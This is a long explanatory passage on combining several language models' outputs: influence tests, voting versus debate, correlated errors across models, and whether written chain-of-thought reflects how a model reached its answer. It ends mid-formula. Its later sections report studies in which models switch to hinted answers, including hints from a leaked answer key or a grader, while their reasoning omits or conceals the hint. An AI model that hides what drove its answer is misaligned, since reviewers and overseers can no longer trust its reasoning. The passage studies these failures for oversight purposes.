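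A reasonable defence of the architecture is that many reviewers don't need to know how the models reached their outputs. A dentist who sees that models disagree on a tooth's grade can examine the tooth without knowing why they disagree. Comparison works well as an explanation when someone can check the disputed point directly, as the dentist can. It is less useful for a question like a patient's diagnosis, where an expert's second look may leave the matter just as uncertain.

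### Leaving out one draft

The stored outputs show what the consolidator received, but not which of them affected its result. A reviewer can test this by leaving out one draft, running the consolidator again and seeing what changes. Let $y$ be some feature of the final result, such as "tooth 13 is level 2", and let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the drafts. The influence of draft $i$ on that feature is

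$$I_i(y) = P(y \mid d_1, d_2, d_3) - P(y \mid \text{all drafts except } d_i)$$

This has the same form as Hu and colleagues' measure of a party's contribution to a harm. The engineer can estimate it from repeated runs. A negative value means the draft made the feature less likely.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the dental consolidator always follows the majority and reports a tie as uncertain. These would be the results for tooth 13:

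| Drafts included | Grades for tooth 13 | Final result | Influence of the missing draft on "level 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 2, 2 | Level 2 | |
| Without Pixtral | 2, 2 | Level 2 | 0 |
| Without Qwen2 | 1, 2 | Uncertain | 1 |
| Without Llama | 1, 2 | Uncertain | 1 |

The mistaken grade depended on both Qwen2 and Llama, and Pixtral's correct grade had no effect. The consolidator rated Llama's findings on the lower jaw as least reliable, but without them its report would presumably omit the lower jaw entirely, including the advice to examine it again. A draft can therefore strongly influence the final result even if the consolidator's output states that the draft received little weight.

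Leaving out one draft at a time misses influence that drafts share, as the erasure tests on Hallam's three assessments did. With three drafts, the engineer can solve this by testing all seven combinations that contain at least one draft. Ten runs of each would take 70 calls to the consolidator. Ten drafts would have 1,023 combinations, so the engineer would have to test a sample.

The podcast consolidator is designed to combine three drafts and prioritise details that appear in several of them, so removing one draft also changes how it applies that rule to the other two. A more precise test keeps all three drafts and changes one detail. For example, to find out whether the consolidator favours the OpenAI draft, an engineer could move the sentence about racial profiling from the Llama draft to the OpenAI draft. If the sentence then survived much more often, the consolidator would be responding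 to which draft contained the sentence as well as to its content.

A similar test could show whether the models' names affect the result. The psychiatric consolidator receives each prediction with the name of the model that made it. An engineer could swap the names attached to "Unknown" and one of the PTSD diagnoses, then check whether the final diagnosis or its stated confidence changes. The order of the drafts could also matter, so the engineer should vary it between runs.

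None of the published examples includes such a test, although the stored drafts contain almost everything needed to run one. The test would give better evidence of a draft's influence than the consolidator's own account of how it weighed the drafts. But it would not show why the consolidator weighs them that way, because the consolidator is as opaque as the models that wrote the drafts.

### Replacing the consolidator with a vote

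Some designs combine the answers by a fixed rule. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had three different models discuss a question before voting. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a statement of its confidence. It then reads all the models' answers, explanations and confidence levels and may revise its own. The discussion lasts up to three rounds but stops early if everyone agrees. The final answer is

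$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is model $i$'s answer, $p_i$ is its stated confidence, and $f$ is a function that adjusts the confidence before it becomes a weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if the model chose answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The formula therefore adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the largest total. If Pixtral's grade for tooth 13 had a weight of 0.8 and the other two grades had weights of 0.3, level 1 would win by 0.8 to 0.6, even though most of the models chose level 2.

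A reviewer can recalculate this vote, but not a consolidator's judgment. The weights are harder to explain because they come from each model's self-reported confidence. Voting also suits questions with short answers better than podcast scripts, which a person or model still has to write.

Discussion makes agreement harder to interpret. In Bandara and colleagues' design, the models answer separately, so their agreement can't come from copying one another. In *ReConcile*, three identical answers at the end may mean that two models switched because of what the third wrote. A reviewer would need the answers from before the discussion to know whether the models already agreed. The later rounds are still useful because they show which model changed its answer and what it had just read. But models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, so the reviewer should also run the same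 rounds without showing the models each other's answers.

Unlike Bandara and colleagues, Chen and colleagues compared their method with alternatives. They tested it with ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 on seven sets of reasoning problems, using samples of 100 questions for most of them. It beat earlier methods that used a single model or several copies of one model, by up to 11.4%. They also found that much of the benefit came from using different models.

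That result does not settle whether several models are worth using. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that one model with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method across a wide range of reasoning tasks. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked examples. Both papers tested models that are now old, but they suggest that a fair test of Bandara and colleagues' architecture would be whether it beats both one well-prompted model and a simple vote on the same cases. If it did no better, a company might still want several models because their disagreements help reviewers, but the company could not claim that the extra calls made its decisions more accurate.

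Companies have begun to sell this kind of comparison to the public. In 2026, the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends a question to three models and has a fourth combine their answers. According to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, the combined answer shows where the models agree and differ. At launch, the models included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Product Hunt's launch listing, *Model Council in Perplexity*, advertises a "higher-confidence answer", but users could become more confident without the answers being more accurate.

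A summary of agreements and differences is quicker to read than three long answers, and many users will be satisfied with it. But a model writes that summary, and the radio example shows that such a model can misquote an answer and then count that answer as support. For an important question, the user should compare the three original answers, at least on the disputed point.

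## When is agreement between models evidence that an answer is right?

The consolidator wrote "All assessors agree" about Ruth Hallam's claim, and most readers would count that in favour of the refusal. How much it should count depends on how often the three models are wrong together, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a policy covers a loss, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of cases and all three are right in $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is therefore

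$$\frac{0.008}{0.008 + 0.512} \approx 1.5\%$$

Now suppose that 10% of questions defeat all three models at once, and that they err independently on the rest. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time overall, so its error rate $a$ on the other questions must satisfy $0.10 + 0.90a = 0.20$, which gives $a = 1/9$. All three are wrong in $0.10 + 0.90 \times (1/9)^3 = 10.12\%$ of cases and right in $0.90 \times (8/9)^3 = 63.21\%$. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is now

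$$\frac{0.1012}{0.1012 + 0.6321} \approx 13.8\%$$

Testing each model separately would give the same results in both cases, but in the second case a unanimous answer is wrong nine times as often. The models also agree more often, on 73% of questions instead of 52%, so they look more dependable. Adding models doesn't help. If ten models all failed on the same 10% of questions, about 27% of their unanimous answers would be wrong, because errors by individual models would prevent many unanimous correct answers, while all ten would still agree on the shared failures.

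The first calculation follows the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of eleven 98.8%. In the second calculation, where the models share failures, the majority can be right at most 90% of the time, however many models vote.

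*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a similar result for questions with several options. A large enough group will pick the right answer even if each voter chooses it less than half the time, as long as it is the most likely choice. The general guarantee needs more than $K/\Delta^2$ voters, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Delta$ is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 voters. The paper also gives a sharper result for small groups, but both results assume that the voters answer independently.

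### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers relied on the same assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

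Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

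Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

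Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to their objections. The original conclusion covered only one small program and did not rule out that several versions could be more reliable than one. But the experiment did show that engineers could not calculate the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

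### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. On questions with more options, they could give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would alert a reviewer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong option, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

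Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably favour them too. This affects the explanation for why models agree, but a reviewer sees two matching wrong answers whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues found that, in the larger collection, two models from the same company matched on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same architecture matched 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An insurer that buys models from three vendors could therefore be getting less variety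 than it thinks.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two independent models that are equally accurate. A value of zero means no more agreement than independence would give. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The measure rose with accuracy, so the better models made more similar mistakes.

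The cause is still uncertain. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions increased similarity only slightly, and that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. An unusual architecture did not seem to add much variety. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text, but these comparisons do not test it.

### What the 2026 measurements add

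A common way to express shared error is to ask how many independent models a group is worth. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then $N$ models are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

In the example with shared failures, $\rho$ is 0.44, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more models could never raise that number above $1/\rho$, or 2.25.

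That invented correlation is realistic. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured the correlation between models on reasoning problems, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured it for 17 models that answer questions about images. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, from nine developers. The four papers calculate the correlation differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

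| Study | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 (leading models) |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Choosing models from different developers helped a little in three of the four studies and not at all in the fourth. Even small models share most of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between models' errors in rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

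In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, pairs of one leading model and one open-weight model had the lowest error correlation, at 0.07. The open-weight models were less accurate on that test, so a company that mixed them in would get more independent errors but lower accuracy. The study does not explain why the leading models share so many errors.

Chen argues that pairwise correlation is the wrong measure to use, because it doesn't determine how often a whole group of models fails together. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together in 0%, 12.5% or 25% of cases. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%.

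All the models failed on the same 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers, but on practically none when they could choose from a list. With dozens of models and a few options, at least one model will usually guess right. An insurer whose models write assessments is closer to the written-answer case.

These counts are small, and the 95% interval for the 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%. When all the models fail, they may give different wrong answers, and that disagreement would still warn a reviewer. A mistake in the answer key also makes every good model look wrong, so some of the 17 failures may be errors in the key.

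### What disagreement catches

If two equally accurate models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, disagreement raises the chance that the first is wrong from 20% to 50%, however correlated their errors are. The comparison exposes fewer errors when the correlation is higher. If both models have error rate $\alpha$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the second disagrees with the first on a share $(1-\alpha)(1-\rho)$ of the first one's errors.

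With $\alpha = 0.2$ and the correlations from *LLMs as a Jury*, the formula gives:

| Source of the second answer | Correlation | First model's errors exposed | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | 0.68 | 26% | 17% |
| A model from the same family | 0.52 | 38% | 15% |
| A model from another family | 0.47 | 42% | 14% |
| An independent model (hypothetical) | 0 | 80% | 6% |

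Asking a model from another family exposes about 1.7 times as many errors as asking the same model again, but still misses more than half of them.

Copies of a very capable model can be almost useless as a check on each other. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model each infer what a teammate believed. In cases where the models had evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that second figure would have been 0.15%. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes, but disagreement between its copies exposed a smaller share of them.

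Agreement among repeated answers from one model is a weak signal in other tests too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement predicted correctness in every setting, but the correlation was never above 0.6. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each model with its reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

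Using different models can also improve the final answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of four models scored 70.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while one model scored 43.3% after 32 attempts. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the panel probably solved 21 and the single model 13. Some of this gap could come from a stronger model on the panel rather than from variety.

Chen reduced this problem by choosing models of similar accuracy. Three such models beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On a second test, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. When the models were not matched for accuracy, a majority vote of three did worse on average than its best member, by 10 points on the harder questions, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

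A reviewer can also compare models without asking the second for an answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how surprised a second model is by the first one's output, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_B(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the tokens of the first model's answer to input $x$, and $p_B$ is the probability that the second model assigns to each token after reading the ones before it. If the insurer had used a model that reads dates day first to check step 0 of Hallam's run this way, "2026-04-05" would have scored badly. The method needs token probabilities, which some providers don't return, and its developers don't claim that it always beats resampling.

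### When the models read each other's answers

All these comparisons assume the models answer separately. In a debate, as in *ReConcile*, they read each other's answers before voting. Choi and colleagues asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote.

They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions and compared nine forms of debate with a simple vote on the first answers. These are the average accuracies:

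| Model | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate 76%. Over the other six sets, the two are practically tied. On medical questions, every form of debate beat the vote for Qwen but lost to it for Llama. The safer conclusion is that debate takes more computation and doesn't reliably improve on voting.

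Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple theory. Treat a model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, one colour per answer. Each time the model reads an answer, it adds a ball of that colour. If $p_t$ is the share of balls for the right answer after round $t$, and the models start with similar beliefs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{beliefs after round } t] = p_t$$

The share may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it does not change. The theory does not account for models' ability to recognise a good argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with another theory, in which debate can beat voting if one answer points strongly towards the truth. Which theory fits better probably depends on whether the models can recognise such an answer.

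For a reviewer, debate's effect on agreement matters more than a point or two of accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models. They had three copies of each model debate, and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. Debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. But the debating copies all settled on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the copies that worked alone.

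After twelve rounds, at least 94% of the groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups without discussion. By the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$, the three debaters were then equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent models, so their final agreement was little more evidence than one model's answer.

The majority usually wins these debates. Of the groups that split two to one and later became unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's initial answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models that started in a correct majority almost always stayed right, while those in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less reliably. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that discussion can expose a mistake or suppress the one correct answer, and that existing systems cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

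### Reading unanimity, a split and a lone dissenter

When all the models agree, the reviewer should first look for what they had in common. Hallam's assessors worked from one claim record, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the date in it is right. If the models started from separate readings of the original documents, the reviewer should then check whether any of them had been given another's answer.

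The insurer can also measure how often its unanimous decisions are wrong. It could draw 300 of them at random and have claims handlers decide each one again from the original documents. If the handlers found no errors, the insurer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Reviewing only complaints would give a misleading figure, because few customers complain about a payment they should not have received.

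When models split, it is better to check the disputed point than to accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An insurer could similarly send the claim to a person. This is expensive if splits are common, and they occur in 48% and 27% of cases in the two calculations at the start.

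In the second calculation, a unanimous answer is wrong more often (13.8% of the time) than the majority answer in a split (11%), because a split shows that the question isn't one that every model gets wrong. Real questions don't divide so neatly into two kinds, but insurers that review only the splits should still send some unanimous decisions to a person.

If the models are about equally good, a lone dissenter is usually wrong, but when the majority is wrong, at least one model is often right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This means that some model in the minority was right in about nine out of ten of the majority's errors. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87%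 of the time, so their agreement would have looked convincing.

The dissenter's record can change the result. Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time disagrees with two that are right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds that the dissenter is right are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.30}{0.70}\right)^2 \approx 3.5 \text{ to } 1$$

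If the two weaker models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement counts for less and the odds are higher still.

Without such a record, the reviewer has to check whether the dissenter's reason points to something in the documents. The reviewer has to read the models' reasons even when the votes are unanimous. A count of the recommendations on Hallam's claim would not show model C's doubt about the invoice, which a claims handler could have settled by phoning the plumber.

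## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Model C flagged a possible problem with the invoice. A claims handler can check this against the invoice in the file without knowing anything about model C. It is harder to find out whether the problem affected C's recommendation. Like many current models, C writes a chain of thought before it answers. It might write that the invoice is late for a leak in April, then that the loss happened before the cover began, and then recommend refusal. A reviewer will naturally read this as a record of how C reached its recommendation.

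Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to show how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards. A model produces each token from all the tokens before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the original file can affect the answer too, and the model may already have been likely to refuse before it began reasoning. Researchers usually can't observe the real process and compare it with the text, so they change the input or the reasoning and check whether the output changes as it would if the reasoning were faithful.

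### Planting a hint

In the most common test, a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

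Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when the answer there was wrong. Their written reasoning contained detailed justifications for the wrong answers but no mention of the position.

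Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models from nine developers. He used 498 exam questions and six types of hint, for 41,832 runs. Five of the hint types add text to the question, and they changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those runs.

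| What the hint tells the model | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

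The rate also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

Workflows routinely give models somebody else's opinion or an answer from an earlier step, and these resemble the two hints that the tested models acknowledged least often. Ruth Hallam's consolidator received three recommendations to refuse. If it simply followed them, its reasoning might still discuss the policy as though it had assessed the claim itself. Exam questions are very different from insurance claims, so an insurer should run its own test. It could add a line to some test files stating that a senior claims handler favours refusal, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

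### How far to trust the rates

Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. His hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge may have accepted weaker acknowledgments. The choice of judge makes a large difference. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall, compared with 69.7% for the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 98.9% and 68.3%.

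Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth type of hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and it produced 186 switches. If chance alone caused that many switches for every type of hint, it would account for 186 of the 650 in the table's first row, and reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate in those cases. The rate for the remaining cases could then be as high as 50%, which would still be the lowest in the table but much less alarming.

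### The reasoning and the answer say different things

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) is a second analysis of the same experiment. In the 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer, Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
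| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was an extreme case. Keywords appeared in its reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers.

This could have more ordinary explanations than concealment. The prompt told the models to select one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter omits the hint along with all other reasoning. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint, especially when it runs to thousands of tokens. Young suggests that the gap comes from training, because developers often reward only the final answer.

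A company loses evidence if it keeps a model's answers but discards its written reasoning. If the insurer stored only the assessors' finished assessments, a reviewer might never learn that one assessor had given weight to the handler's opinion.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A hint test shows whether the reasoning leaves out one known influence, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To test that, Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened Claude models' chains of thought, added mistakes to them or reworded them, and then let the models answer. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has lost an important step, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. They found that the effect of these changes varied widely between tasks.

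The insurer could do this with model C, which runs on the insurer's own servers. The engineer would leave the claim record unchanged, change "5 April" to "4 May" in C's reasoning, and let C continue from there. If C still recommended refusal, it would probably be taking the date from the record, and its written comparison of the two dates would have little effect on its recommendation.

The results can be misread whether or not the answer changes. Barez and colleagues point out that edited reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer could be a reaction to strange text. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model often has several ways to reach the same result. Deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from the working for a square root may make no difference to a model that has also memorised the answer. The engineer had the same problem when deleting the three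 assessments one at a time.

A more elaborate test changes the model instead of the text, so it requires access to the model's weights. Researchers adjust the weights until the model has "unlearned" one step of its reasoning, then ask the question again without letting it write any reasoning. If the answer changes, the written step matched something in the model that the answer depended on.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

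In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, first circulated in 2025, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested models without planting hints or editing their reasoning. Those methods are artificial, and a critic could say that models behave better in normal use. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, with exactly one yes answer per pair. They then collected ten answers to each question from 15 leading models.

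Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no. When it was asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it ignored the hemispheres in one response, argued that "south of" meant little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

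One inconsistent answer could be a slip, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole type of question, and the less accurate answers followed that lean. The rates ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.37%.

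These low figures don't contradict the hint tests, although both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's 25% is a share of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, including many that the model could answer from knowledge. The pair test also detects a bias only when it is strong enough to reverse an answer.

The contradictions may also arise because changing the wording changes which facts a model recalls. The written reasoning might then accurately show how the model reached its answer, even if the facts are wrong. In the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain.

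Arcuschin and colleagues also found gaps in the written reasoning behind correct answers to hard mathematics problems. One problem asked for which exponents an equation has whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for exponent 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every exponent from 2 up. The text contained no such examination, so it did not establish the model's correct answer. In a separate chat, the same model classified the step as invalid.

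An insurer could test a model with opposite questions about past claims, asking whether the loss came before the cover began and, separately, whether the cover began before the loss. Contradictory answers would show that something is wrong, even if the provider returns no reasoning.

### When the answer depends on the working

Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without writing down the steps, so the written steps are part of how they get the answer. The same can be true of a language model on a hard task. On an easier task, a model can reach the answer without written steps, so any reasoning it writes first may play no part in producing the answer.

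Many tasks seem to be easy enough for models to do without written reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. They found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On one broad set of exam questions, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or response contained an equals sign. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that even models trained to reason at length did as well or better when a prompt made them skip the long reasoning, provided that they could make several attempts at each problem.

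Hallam's assessors had to notice that 5 April comes before 1 May. They could surely do this without writing anything, so their written reasoning on the point is weak evidence of how they decided. An assessor that had to calculate a payout from several repair costs, an excess and two separate limits would be much more likely to need to write out its steps, so a reviewer could put more trust in its written reasoning.

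A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer, yet leave out something that affected the answer. For example, a model assessing an insurance claim might need every line of its calculation to reach the payout, but take the value of the old floor from an estimate it never mentions. The length of the reasoning may also matter more than its content. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved more problems when given meaningless filler tokens, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation. A drop in accuracy when the reasoning is removed therefore doesn't prove that the model used its content.

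### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from this evidence that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless something else confirms it. They expect a language model's architecture to make its chain of thought incomplete. The model does much of its work in parallel, but a chain of thought is a single line of text, so it can describe at most one of several routes to the answer.

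They also looked at 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning shows what the model computed. Of the 35 papers in medicine, 14 did. GPT-4o classified most of the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

The main reply is Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that any short account of a large computation leaves things out, so reasoning that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the high failure rate on the hint test. Across three small models, three question sets and three types of hint, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that came with a switched answer failed. They then applied other tests to these failures. When they replaced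 the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Where they could apply the unlearning test, it found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the texts from one model.

Their next argument is weaker. They sampled up to 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint:

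$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. With the professor hint, the figure for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign of incomplete reasoning. But this measure can never fall as $k$ grows. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.9. They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the figures for the other hints barely rose. However, random mentions would also barely raise the figure if they were rare enough. At a rate of 0.1%, it would reach only 0.016 at $k = 16$.

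The causal test is the best part of the reply. Let $x$ be a question, $x_h$ the same question with a hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes for each. Let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. On average over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

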